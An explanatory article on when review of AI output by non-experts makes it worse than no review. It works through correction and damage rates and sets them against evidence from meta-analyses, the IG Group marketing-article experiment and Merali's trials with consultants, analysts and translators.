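# When review by non-experts makes AI output worse than no review

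## How a review step can lower quality

Human review of AI output means having a person check, edit or approve what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it. Companies use it for text and code, hospitals for scans, and AI developers for the data they train their models on. Some laws require it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, partly so that people interpret the output correctly, according to *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025). The practice rests on a belief that a second look can only help, because at worst the reviewer notices nothing and the output stays the same.

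Most reviewers sometimes change outputs that were already right. A reviewer who fixes some errors but spoils some good outputs may raise or lower overall quality, depending heavily on how good the AI was to begin with.

The right baseline for judging a review step is the quality of the AI's output when nobody changes it. Many studies instead test whether people do better with an AI than without one. An AI can help a person a great deal while the pair still does worse than the AI alone.

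### Editing, approving and labelling

"Review" can mean editing, approval or override. In editing, the reviewer changes the output itself, as technology staff did with marketing articles in an experiment at the trading firm IG. In approval, the reviewer accepts or rejects the text or recommendation without changing it. After a rejection, either the reviewer substitutes their own decision (an override), the AI tries again, or nobody gets an answer.

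In labelling, an annotator marks an answer as right or wrong, or picks the better of two, and a developer trains a model on these labels. The answer itself usually isn't given to anyone to use. A mistake in the label shows up later, in the trained model's behavior.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that every output is either right or wrong. Let a be the AI's accuracy when nobody reviews it. Let c, the correction rate, be the share of the AI's wrong outputs that are right after review, and let d, the damage rate, be the share of its right outputs that are wrong after review. The outputs that are right at the end are the right ones that survived, a(1 − d), plus the wrong ones that the reviewer repaired, (1 − a)c. So:

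accuracy after review = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

Subtracting a gives the change that review brings about, (1 − a)c − a·d. Review raises accuracy only if

(1 − a)c > a·d

Out of 1,000 outputs, an AI with accuracy a = 0.90 gets 900 right and 100 wrong on average. A reviewer who fixes 30% of wrong outputs (c = 0.30) and spoils 5% of right ones (d = 0.05) will fix 30 and spoil 45, so accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.885. This reviewer is not obviously bad at the job, since they are six times as likely to fix a wrong output as to spoil a right one. Accuracy still falls because there are nine times as many right outputs as wrong ones.

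Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition for systems in which one language model revises another's answer, and states it in terms of odds as c > d × a/(1 − a). The multiplier a/(1 − a) is 3 when the AI is right 75% of the time and 19 when it is right 95% of the time. The table shows what this means for the reviewer.

| AI accuracy (a) | Right outputs for each wrong one | Highest tolerable d if c = 0.20 | Highest tolerable d if the reviewer fixes every error |
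|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 6.7% | 33% |
| 90% | 9 | 2.2% | 11% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

When an AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who fixes every error still lowers accuracy if they spoil more than one in 19 of the correct outputs. A reviewer who improved the output of last year's model may therefore harm the output of this year's more accurate one, even if they are no worse at reviewing.

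Reviewers may well also get worse as AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that better AI makes the remaining errors rarer, and that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. In the model of *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), if an employer pays reviewers only by observed accuracy, the cost of keeping them attentive grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. So c is likely to drop just when the multiplier requires it to be higher.

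In Reitich's own experiments, review lowered a stronger model's accuracy and raised a weaker one's. The reviewers were models rather than people, but the effect still depends on how many wrong answers review corrects and how many right ones it breaks. On 500 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.2 got 419 right by itself, which left it few errors to fix and many right answers to lose. When it solved the problems again with a worked solution from a second model, Mistral, in view, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles swapped, Mistral had many more errors to fix. It corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers, broke 10 of its 173 right ones, and rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

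Total scores before and after review don't show how many right answers the reviewer broke or how many wrong ones it fixed. Reitich cites a published result in which GPT-4, asked to correct its own work, dropped from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. It may have broken eight answers and fixed none, or broken 17 and fixed all nine of its mistakes. Those would be very different reviewers and would need different remedies.

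The formula assumes that each output is either right or wrong, but many outputs, such as articles, vary in quality. The same logic applies to these if the average improvement to weak passages is compared with the average harm to good ones, but c and d then need a cut-off or a score. The formula also leaves out the cost of review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule that compares the expected loss with and without review. In the notation used here, review is worthwhile when (1 − a)c − a·d > k/L, where k is the cost of a review and L is the cost of an error. If a review costs $2 and an error costs $100, review has to raise accuracy by more than two percentage points to pay for itself.

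A review can lower accuracy and still reduce total harm, because some errors are worse than others. In the example above, this would happen if each of the 30 errors fixed would have done ten times as much harm as each of the 45 new ones.

### Errors that reviewers let through

An endorsement error occurs when a reviewer approves a wrong output. It leaves the output unchanged, although it is the failure people usually have in mind when they worry about careless review. If a reviewer approves everything, c and d are both 0, and accuracy after review is still a.

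A reviewer can make output worse only by changing it or wrongly rejecting it. Rejecting a right answer loses it if nothing takes its place, and risks a wrong answer if something does. People who believe review can only help are assuming that reviewers err only by approving wrong outputs (endorsement errors). *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* makes this assumption in its mathematical model. The reviewer in the model either corrects an AI error or passes it on, and never breaks a right output, so accuracy can't fall below the AI-alone baseline, whoever does the reviewing.

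Endorsement errors leave the output unchanged, so they do harm indirectly. They can create false assurance, where people rely more heavily on an output because someone has signed it off. The sign-off can also displace a better check. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and an automated test catches and repairs half of its errors, raising accuracy to 95%. If a manager replaces the test with a human reviewer who corrects 20% of the errors and introduces none (c = 0.20, d = 0), accuracy falls to 92%.

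A review step may also displace a legal check. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) note that some protections in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a nominal human reviewer may remove those protections. They define humanwashing as claiming human involvement in a way that makes a system look safer than anyone has shown it to be. They also cite Green (2022), who argues that oversight policies for government algorithms let agencies adopt flawed systems and escape accountability for the damage.

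The last way a review step can lower quality is through training. When an annotator approves a wrong answer, the approval becomes a label, and the developer then trains a model towards similar answers. So even when review makes the current output no worse, it may make the next model's outputs worse.

### Why a non-expert may fix little and spoil much

A non-expert, in the sense used here, is a person without training or working experience in the domain of the output, whatever their skill elsewhere. A superb engineer is a non-expert on a tax return. To see why such a person may have a low c and a high d, it helps to split each rate in two, as *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) does for a system that checks and regenerates an AI's scientific claims:

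c = chance of noticing a wrong output × chance of repairing it once noticed

d = chance of suspecting a right output × chance of breaking it once suspected

A reviewer who notices half of the errors and repairs 40% of those has c = 0.20. If the same reviewer also suspects one in ten correct outputs and breaks half of those, then d = 0.05. This reviewer would slightly improve the output of an AI that is 75% accurate but worsen the output of one that is 90% accurate, as the table above shows.

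Domain knowledge affects all four chances. An AI-drafted contract might contain the sentence "Time is of the essence." In English law, those words can entitle one party to end the contract if the other misses a deadline. An editor who isn't a lawyer may mistake them for a cliché and damage the contract by cutting them. The same editor may miss a badly drafted limit on liability because it reads smoothly. If they do suspect the clause, they may not know how to fix it.

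*Keeping an Eye on AI (2026)* describes oversight as a signal-detection task, in which the overseer has to notice relevant cues and distinguish them from irrelevant ones. Someone without domain expertise still notices cues, such as fluency, length, a confident tone or an unfamiliar term, but these may have little to do with whether the output is right. This is presumably why, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), organizations typically give the overseer's role to domain experts or people trained specifically to detect AI failures.

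Damage is not inevitable. A non-expert who doubts a correct output does no damage by looking it up or asking someone. One who only flags problems and leaves the repair to others may have a d close to zero. The danger comes from letting reviewers with weak judgment change the output, and how large that danger is in practice is an empirical question.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People can accept a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs, which psychologists call automation bias, or discard output they would have done better to keep, which they call algorithm aversion. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reviews evidence of both, including cases where a wrong AI result led radiologists to the wrong diagnosis when they would otherwise have got it right.

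Automation bias, the tendency to defer to AI, has received more attention than the wrongful rejection of correct output, and the AI Act itself warns of it. But it is the less dangerous of the two when the baseline is the AI working alone. A radiologist misled by an incorrect AI reading does worse than a radiologist without AI, but no worse than the AI. If reviewers always defer, accuracy is exactly that of the AI alone (a). Reviewers with automation bias correct few of the AI's errors (c is low), which explains why review often fails to help. Review can make the output worse only if someone rejects or alters something correct.

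In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* offers some reasons why people worsen the decisions of a system that outperforms them. The person responsible for a decision wants to contribute something, and approving the system's output unchanged feels wrong. People underrate the system even after seeing its accuracy figures. They also tend to dismiss advice from a machine that they would take from a human. The article uses the German verb *verschlimmbessern*, which means to make something worse by trying to improve it.

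In the simplest case, a reviewer overrides the AI with no sense of where it goes wrong. If the AI's accuracy is a, the reviewer's accuracy working alone is h, and the reviewer overrides a share r of cases, then accuracy after review is (1 − r)a + r·h. This is lower than a whenever h is lower than a. With a = 0.90, h = 0.60 and r = 0.20, review lowers accuracy from 0.90 to 0.84. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall can still help, but only if they are right more often than the AI on the cases they override.

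*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that developers build many AI systems to outperform human experts, and institutions then appoint those same experts to oversee them.

The same reviewer can show both biases, accepting a fluent mistake and rejecting a correct answer that looks strange. It is therefore more useful to ask whether reviewers' trust rises and falls with the AI's accuracy from case to case than whether they trust AI too much or too little in general.

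### The average over 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) is the best-known meta-analysis of the evidence. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had to report how well humans did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. This is close to review, though the AI often gave advice rather than a finished piece of work.

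The measure is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The human-AI combinations did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, the combinations did not achieve complementarity, which means that a human and an AI together beat either alone.

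The −0.23 compares the human-AI combination with the better of the two, so it is not quite proof that humans make AI worse, though people often cite it that way. In some of the experiments, the human alone did better than the AI, and the combination did worse than the human. The supplement to the preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), gives the comparison with AI alone as g = +0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62, so if anything the human helped.

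In the 249 effect sizes where the AI outperformed the human, the human-AI combination did worse than the AI alone by about half a standard deviation (g = −0.53). This is the relevant result for deciding whether a weaker reviewer should check a stronger AI's work. In the 121 effect sizes where the human was stronger, the combination outperformed both the human and the AI working alone (g = 0.46).

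Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. They illustrate it with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
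| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The 69% is about what the random-override formula gives if participants rejected the AI's answer in two of every nine cases, regardless of whether it was wrong. They may not have behaved that way, but their result is no better than if they had. The 90% on birds is higher than any random mixture of 73% and 81% can produce, so those participants must have had some ability to tell when to overrule the AI.

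The kind of task mattered as well. In decision tasks, where participants chose among set options or gave a number, human-AI combinations performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, which involved open-ended work such as producing text or images, they performed better (g = 0.19). This difference is statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks is not, and it rests on only 34 effect sizes, so it is not good evidence that editing is safe.

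The experiments behind these averages are also old, dating from 2020 to 2023, and most involve systems other than generative AI. By year of publication, the effect against the better party was −0.56 in 2020, −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023, with wide intervals around zero for the last two years. Judging by those numbers alone, the loss may have been disappearing.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search and code the literature on generative AI, and its October 2026 release draws on 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again beat humans alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most of the experiments never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The shortfall has appeared in two almost separate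 sets of studies, but its size has been less consistent.

The most serious objection to the 2024 average is about the design of the experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials in which participants never learned whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with this feedback. Results in those conditions were tentatively better (g = 0.12, against −0.17 without feedback), and the estimate was 0.30 when participants got both feedback and an explanation of the AI's output. No experiment varied feedback directly, so other differences between the studies may account for this. Still, people who never see outcomes plausibly can't learn when to overrule a machine. Many working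 reviewers never see outcomes either, so the 2024 average may describe them fairly well.

In the 2024 data, experiments with expert participants and experiments with non-experts both averaged −0.23. These averages don't isolate the effect of expertise, because the two groups were mostly doing different tasks with different AIs, and a specialist can be weaker than an AI built to beat specialists, just as a layperson can. To isolate the effect of knowledge, researchers have to give the same output to people at different knowledge distances, meaning how far their working knowledge is from what the task needs.

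## Technology staff editing marketing articles at a trading firm

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at IG Group, a UK-based derivatives trading firm where web analysts write investing articles for the company's website. The researchers gave the same AI tool and writing assignment to three groups of employees whose expertise ranged from close to this work to far from it. With the AI's help, marketing staff wrote articles about as good as the analysts' own, but software developers and data scientists did not. One of the researchers says that the technologists often made the AI's text worse by editing it. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a grade for the unedited text.

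### The experiment

*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) reports 78 participants: 12 web analysts, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists. According to Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026), the marketing specialists worked in the analysts' department and had a general idea of what the analysts did, but had never written such articles. The technology specialists had no background in marketing or writing.

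Participants first outlined an article, choosing its structure, keywords and key points, and then wrote it in full. The researchers randomly chose who could use IG's custom generative AI tool. Each outline and article received a grade from 1 to 5. According to Rand, the researchers judged the articles' clarity and writing competence using a scoring chart from IG's head of research, but according to Harvard Business Review, IG executives did the rating. The researchers also interviewed participants before and after the writing.

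Access to the AI was randomly assigned, so comparing technologists who had it with technologists who didn't is a fair test of its effect on them. The technologists may differ from the marketing staff in writing practice, taste and interest in the task, as well as in marketing knowledge, because job roles were not randomly assigned.

### Grades and time

| Average grade out of 5 | Web analysts | Marketing specialists | Technology specialists |
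|---|---|---|---|
| Outline without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Outline with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Article without AI | highest of the three (no figure) | no figure | 3.42 |
| Article with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.42 (or 3.38) |

The published accounts differ slightly on the average scores for the technologists' articles. Rand gives 3.42 for those written with AI, while Harvard Business Review gives 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without, possibly because someone swapped two figures. Either way, AI changed the technologists' average by no more than 0.04 points.

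The AI raised the grades of the technologists' outlines by a full point but did not improve the grades of their articles, which ended up about 13% below those of the other two groups. Across all participants, it cut the average time for an outline from about 63 minutes to 23, and for an article from 87 minutes to 22. If the technologists were typical, they produced articles of the same quality as before in a quarter of the time, which many firms would accept.

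### What the technologists did to the drafts

In *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (2026), Candelon and Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, use the interviews to explain the gap. Technologists removed persuasive language because they saw no value in "marketing spin". They also cut calls to action, such as invitations to open an account, and shortened articles below the best length for search engines.

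The technology staff seem to have made these cuts because they edited the articles as they would technical documentation, where brevity and directness are virtues. One participant removed large portions of the AI's text because he preferred articles that were "clear and direct". This contributed to the damage rate because his standards made him suspicious of effective passages, and he didn't know enough about marketing to keep them.

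A data scientist described a different problem. Having never written a marketing article, this participant didn't fully understand the catchy hooks the AI had suggested, and "added random stuff" to make the text sound more like marketing. An instruction to cut less might have helped the first editor, but it wouldn't have helped this one.

Marketing specialists also edited the drafts, apparently with better results. Olga Pirog, formerly IG's global head of data and AI transformation, told Harvard Business Review that the specialists knew what good content looked like and lacked only the experience of writing it. If Pirog is right, a reviewer needs to recognize good work in the field but doesn't need to be able to produce it. The outline grades partly fit this. Without AI, the marketing specialists and the technologists scored about the same on outlines (3.04 and 3.02), yet with AI the specialists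 wrote clearly better articles. They may have been better writers to begin with, so their grades for articles written without AI would be a better test.

### Why outlines may be easier to judge

The researchers' explanation is that outlining follows a template. The AI proposes headings and keywords, and even a novice can tell whether they are reasonable. Writing finished prose requires many small judgments about tone, emphasis and what will appeal to the audience, which people learn to make mostly by doing the work. Edward McFowland, another of the researchers, told Rand that outlining also suits technologists because they are used to structured thinking.

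The three groups may instead have scored equally because most people left the tool's outlines alone. If those outlines were worth about 4.1, each group would have scored about that whether or not anyone in it could judge an outline. The equal grades suggest that the technologists didn't make the outlines worse, but they don't show that the technologists would have caught a bad one.

Without AI, the technologists also scored higher on articles (about 3.4) than on outlines (3.02), which is some evidence against the idea that writing demands more expertise than outlining. However, the two sets of grades may not be comparable, because raters may have been more lenient with articles.

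A good grade for an outline may also overstate how good the finished article will be. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned research ideas, some from other experts and some from a language model. Expert reviewers scored the ideas beforehand and the finished projects afterward, and scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts'. Candelon and Bojinov argue that the IG results suggest the bottleneck is the implementer's distance from the field, not the idea. But distance can't explain the larger fall in the 2025 study, because experts carried out both kinds of idea. Some of the AI's outlines at IG may likewise have had weaknesses that appeared only in the writing, and the analysts and marketing staff may have been better than the technology staff at working around them.

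### Did editing lower the grades?

None of the accounts of the experiment by Rand, Harvard Business Review, Candelon and Bojinov, and the workplace publication Charter reports a grade for an unedited AI article. Without that baseline, the half-point gap between marketing staff and technologists doesn't show whether either group's edits made the drafts better or worse. The table shows what the gap would mean under four hypothetical grades for the unedited draft, assuming that everyone started from drafts of the same quality.

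| Grade of the unedited draft | Effect of marketing staff's edits | Effect of technologists' edits |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | none | −0.5 |
| 3.6 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| 3.4 | +0.5 | none |
| 3.0 | +0.9 | +0.4 |

The technologists did worse than no review only if the unedited AI draft would have scored above about 3.4. The interviews about harmful cuts suggest that it would have. But Bojinov also told Charter that people working in a field they don't understand are "just performing at the baseline of the model," meaning they may catch a blatant mistake but generally can't improve the text. That matches the 3.4 row, in which the technologists did no harm and the marketing staff added half a point. Harvard Business Review reports that many technologists copied and pasted the AI's suggestions, which would also leave the text close to the AI-alone baseline.

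Each account could be true of some of the technologists. If some pasted the draft unchanged and the others made it worse, the unedited draft must have scored somewhat above 3.4, by an unknown amount. Pirog's remark that the tool produced "solid first drafts" doesn't help estimate that amount, particularly since Pirog adds that expert writers then refined them.

The gap may also have arisen before the editing began. Participants used the tool themselves, so they probably edited different drafts. McFowland says the marketing specialists were better at finding the information they needed and using it to fill gaps, which could describe better prompting as easily as better editing. Technologists who didn't know what to ask for would have started with weaker drafts.

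The reported edits also don't clearly explain the grades. If raters scored clarity and writing competence, as Rand says, cutting a call to action could lose IG customers without lowering the article's grade. Shortening a wordy draft might have raised its grade.

Researchers could settle most of this by saving every unedited AI draft and having raters grade it alongside the final article, without telling them which was which. Differences between the groups' first drafts would reflect prompting, and the change from draft to final article would reflect editing. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had unedited AI output graded in an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers. The IG experiment is fairly good evidence that the AI didn't help technologists write better articles, but much weaker evidence that their editing did harm.

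### Small groups and a house rubric

Charter notes that the sample was very small, and the comparison of AI-assisted articles uses only part of it. If half of each group had the tool, that comparison rests on about six analysts, 13 marketing specialists and 20 technologists. If grades within each group also had a standard deviation of 0.6, the 95% margin of error on the difference between marketing staff and technologists would be about 0.4 points, so a gap of 0.5 would be barely distinguishable from zero. For analysts against marketing staff, the margin would be about 0.6 points, larger than the gap the researchers call a wall. On these assumptions, the evidence that marketing staff matched the experts is weaker than the evidence that technologists fell behind marketing staff.

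The scoring chart came from IG, and the web analysts write for IG as part of their job, so a high grade partly means that an article resembled what IG already publishes. Someone who doesn't know IG's house style is a poor choice to edit its website, but that doesn't show that outsiders make text worse in general. Some readers might well prefer the version without the marketing language, and the grades don't measure search traffic or new customers.

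The tool dates from 2024, and Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to shift as AI improves. Better drafts would close the gap if technologists didn't edit them, but would help less if technologists kept cutting the same passages.

### Novices who change too little

Other studies suggest that people far from a field often leave bad AI output as it is. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company spend 30 minutes on a data science assignment with an AI agent. They had to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company, using data that didn't record who had left. When the researchers gave the assignment to the agent alone, it built a stand-in for leaving from some of the variables and predicted it from those same variables, so the resulting accuracy of around 90% or more was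 meaningless.

Here the researchers knew that the AI made a serious error when working alone, so participants had something to fix. Fifteen participants got as far as building a model. The error was in seven of the nine models built by people with less data science expertise and four of the six built by people with more, and none of those eleven people noticed it. If all fifteen models would otherwise have contained the error, the less expert group corrected it 22% of the time and the more expert group 33%. The sample is too small for that difference to mean much. Ma and colleagues treat their results as hypotheses for larger studies.

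The experts understood their work better, scoring 51% on questions about what they had built, compared with 22% for the novices. Only two participants showed that they had spotted or deliberately avoided the error, and both were data scientists. One designer admitted to not understanding the agent's output but kept reading it.

People edit AI prose lightly as well. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), participants revised scientific abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI abstracts and felt more confident about those edits. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), on beginners writing audio descriptions, raises the related risk that editors anchor on an AI draft and leave flawed text unchanged or change it only slightly.

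The technologists may have cut IG's articles so freely because they had firm views about prose. A designer reviewing a statistical model may have no views about it, and so approves it. If that is right, knowledge distance alone won't predict whether a reviewer damages output or just lets errors through. That would also depend on whether the reviewer brings standards from another field and feels qualified to apply them.

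## Consultants, analysts and managers working with thirteen models

In Merali's trial of December 2025, experts also graded answers that the AI wrote by itself, a baseline the IG experiment lacked. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, each with one of 13 language models or with none. Larger models wrote much better answers on their own, but people got about the same grades whichever model they used. On average, people using a model did better than a weak model alone but worse than a strong one alone.

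### Tasks, pay and graders

Most participants came from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. Merali screened out about 90% of applicants. The rest had to report a salary above $40,000 and at least a year of experience in their field, and 79% reported at least three years of experience. After random assignment, the AI users did a practice task and then worked with their model through a chat website.

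Each task paid $15, plus a $15 bonus if the answer scored 5 or higher out of 7. The graders had more than five years of experience in the relevant profession. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average.

The comparison with AI alone covers only the five analytical tasks, which a model can complete in text. The other four needed outside tools, for example to draw a project chart. In one analytical task, data analysts advised an online grocer on which of four checkout pages to adopt. In another, managers chose a steel supplier for a construction bid. The models did the same tasks alone, and experts scored their answers with the same rubric.

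### Better models, same grades

People did clearly better on the analytical tasks with AI, averaging 4.34 compared with 3.52 without it. The models' own grades rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and the best models averaged more than 6. But the grades of people using AI stayed near 4.35 regardless of how much compute had gone into the model.

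| Average grade of the model's own answers | Average grade of people using the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4.35 | +0.85 |
| 4.35 | 4.35 | 0 |
| 5.0 | 4.35 | −0.65 |
| 6.0 | 4.35 | −1.65 |

Different people used each model, but random assignment makes the groups comparable on average. People using a weak model achieved complementarity, since their grade of 4.35 was well above both the model's grade and their unaided grade of 3.52. With the strongest models, similar people did much worse than the AI alone. The break-even condition applies here too, because a better answer has fewer errors to fix and more good material that edits can damage.

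It also cost them money. An answer graded 6 earned $30, so someone with a top model could usually have doubled their pay by submitting the model's reply to the full task.

In the checkout task, an experienced person might spoil a good answer. Of 1,000 users who saw the old page, 12.5% completed a purchase, compared with 14.2% of 1,000 who saw the new one. The margin of error on that difference is about three percentage points, so the test doesn't show that the new page is better. A strong model would probably point this out. An analyst who thinks managers want a clear recommendation might change the conclusion to "adopt the new page" and lose marks for it.

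### How firm the numbers are

The AI-only grades cover 109 answers from 11 of the models, or about ten per model. If one model's grades had a standard deviation of 1.5, its average would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The highest of 11 such averages is also likely to be high partly by luck.

The line that Merali fitted through all 109 grades is a safer guide than the best models' averages. It gives a grade of 3.5 for a model trained with 10^23 calculations, 4.5 at 10^25 and 5.0 at 10^26, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2025. It doesn't reach 6 until about 10^28. By this line, people using the largest models lost about 0.65 points rather than 1.65.

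The flat line for people with AI is uncertain too, since it comes from 167 answers. Its slope is −0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.33 to 0.27, so assisted quality may have risen somewhat with better models. It very probably rose more slowly than the models' own quality, because the two slopes differ by 0.54 with a margin of error of about 0.43. That margin treats every answer as independent, and with only 11 models the true margin is probably wider. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that people lost some of the models' improvement, but weak evidence that they lost all of it.

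In the trial, grades on analytical tasks rose by 0.032 points for each month later that a model came out. This trend is significant, but it doesn't necessarily contradict the flat line, because the calculation includes the people without AI and treats them as if they had a model from November 2022. Their low grades would produce an upward slope even if all 13 models were equally useful.

Merali doesn't mention whether the graders knew which answers came from an AI alone. That knowledge could have pushed those grades up or down. By contrast, the graders in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, didn't know who had used AI.

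Blind graders can still reward polished writing. The Boston experiment included a business case designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants without AI reached the right recommendation 84% of the time, against 60% and 71% in the two groups with AI. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong. If the graders in the 2025 trial had the same weakness, some of the strong models' high grades reflect good presentation, and a participant who fixed a mistake but wrote clumsier prose may have lost marks for the writing.

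The comparison with AI alone may also not have been planned in advance. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* describes the trial as preregistered, but the number it cites belongs to an earlier registration, Merali (2024), for a trial with translators. A registration that Merali filed in May 2025 fits better, although the plan was for 250 people in five professions and 16 models. Its public part lists time, earnings and grades as outcomes and doesn't mention AI-only answers, but the full analysis plan, which isn't public, may include them. Until someone repeats the comparison, it is best to treat it as exploratory.

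### Why better models may not have helped

Merali suggests that people pull a strong model's answer back towards their own level. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It analyzed 869 keystroke logs of people revising scientific abstracts, half of them AI-written. Edits to the weakest text raised its scores for qualities such as clear sentence structure, while edits to the strongest text lowered them.

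But this pattern can occur without a personal standard. When Da Silva and colleagues had language models edit the abstracts, the models also improved the weakest and harmed the best. The scores come from formulas rather than expert judgment, and text with an unusually high score will tend to score lower after almost any change.

People pulling the model's answers towards their own level doesn't easily explain flat grades either. If everyone's answer were half their own work and half the model's, grades would rise by about 0.26 points per tenfold increase in compute, half as fast as the model's own grades. Grades would stay exactly flat only if people used less of the model's answer as it got better, which would be odd. However, 0.26 is just inside the confidence interval, so the data don't rule out that people used about half of the model's answer.

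Participants may have stopped working once they thought their answer was good enough for the bonus. This might explain why nobody turned a 6 into a 7, but not why they turned a 6 into a 4, because submitting a strong model's answer unchanged takes the least effort. Stopping early could lower scores if participants asked the model for separate calculations and paragraphs but never for a complete answer.

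In that case the problem is partly prompting, as it may have been at IG. Participants who never saw the text that would have earned a 6 could score lower than the AI alone without having made its output worse.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much prompting matters. They asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture using either the image generator DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target. When the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, they got 51% of that improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts for the better model.

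So ordinary users can benefit from a better model and adapt to it. But the people in that experiment could compare each attempt with the target and had at least ten tries, while nobody showed the consultants and analysts what an answer worth 6 looked like.

Advice on prompting may not be enough to close the gap. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, consultants who had GPT-4 and training materials on prompting scored 5.86 out of 10 on tasks that suited GPT-4, compared with 5.68 for those who had GPT-4 alone. On the case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, the group with the training was right only 60% of the time.

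Some participants may also have largely ignored the model. Participants rated their own use of it at 3.59 out of 5 on average. If a third of the people with a top model had submitted its answer and the rest had worked alone, their average grade would be (6 + 2 × 3.52)/3, or about 4.35. The average would be the same if everyone had used a third of the answer. The first case would produce a cluster of high grades and a cluster of low ones, but the paper reports only averages, so readers can't tell the two cases apart.

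People in the trial didn't simply pass on what the models wrote in reply to the full task, because their grades would then have risen as fast as the models' own. The trial can't distinguish between the other explanations, because Merali varied only the model, not the bonus, the prompts or the way people received the answer. As with the IG experiment, researchers could separate the effects of prompting and editing by grading the chatbot's replies as well as the final answers.

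### The translators whose grades rose

In an earlier trial, Merali (2024) found that AI-assisted work did improve with better models. In that trial, 300 professional translators worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one passage without AI as a test of skill, then five more with one of 13 models or with none. Their grades rose by 0.25 points out of 7 for every tenfold increase in model compute, with a standard error of 0.03.

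The two results may not conflict. A slope of 0.25 is also just inside the confidence interval for the consultants, analysts and managers. The translator estimate comes from 1,391 graded passages, over eight times as many as the later estimate used, and each grade was the average of three graders' scores. Assisted quality may have risen in both trials, with the second too small to detect the increase.

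If the difference is real, I think the task is probably the reason. A translator can paste in a paragraph and get back a complete translation, so clever prompting adds little. They can also check each sentence against the original. The consultants had no original to check against in tasks such as planning how to rescue a cosmetics brand from a viral video.

The translators also had to reach a 6 to earn their bonus, rather than a 5. If people stop working once they expect to earn the bonus, a higher threshold would give them more reason to use a better model's abilities. They were also more familiar with AI, rating their familiarity at 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.62 in the later trial, and they practiced with their model before every task. The trials differ in too many ways to say which of these factors mattered.

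The models had also improved between the trials. If people make AI output worse only when the AI is clearly better than they are, the translators may mostly have worked with models that hadn't reached that point. But the 2024 trial, like the IG experiment, has no grades for unedited AI output. If machine translation by itself gained 0.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, translators who gained 0.25 were falling behind the AI even as their own work got better.

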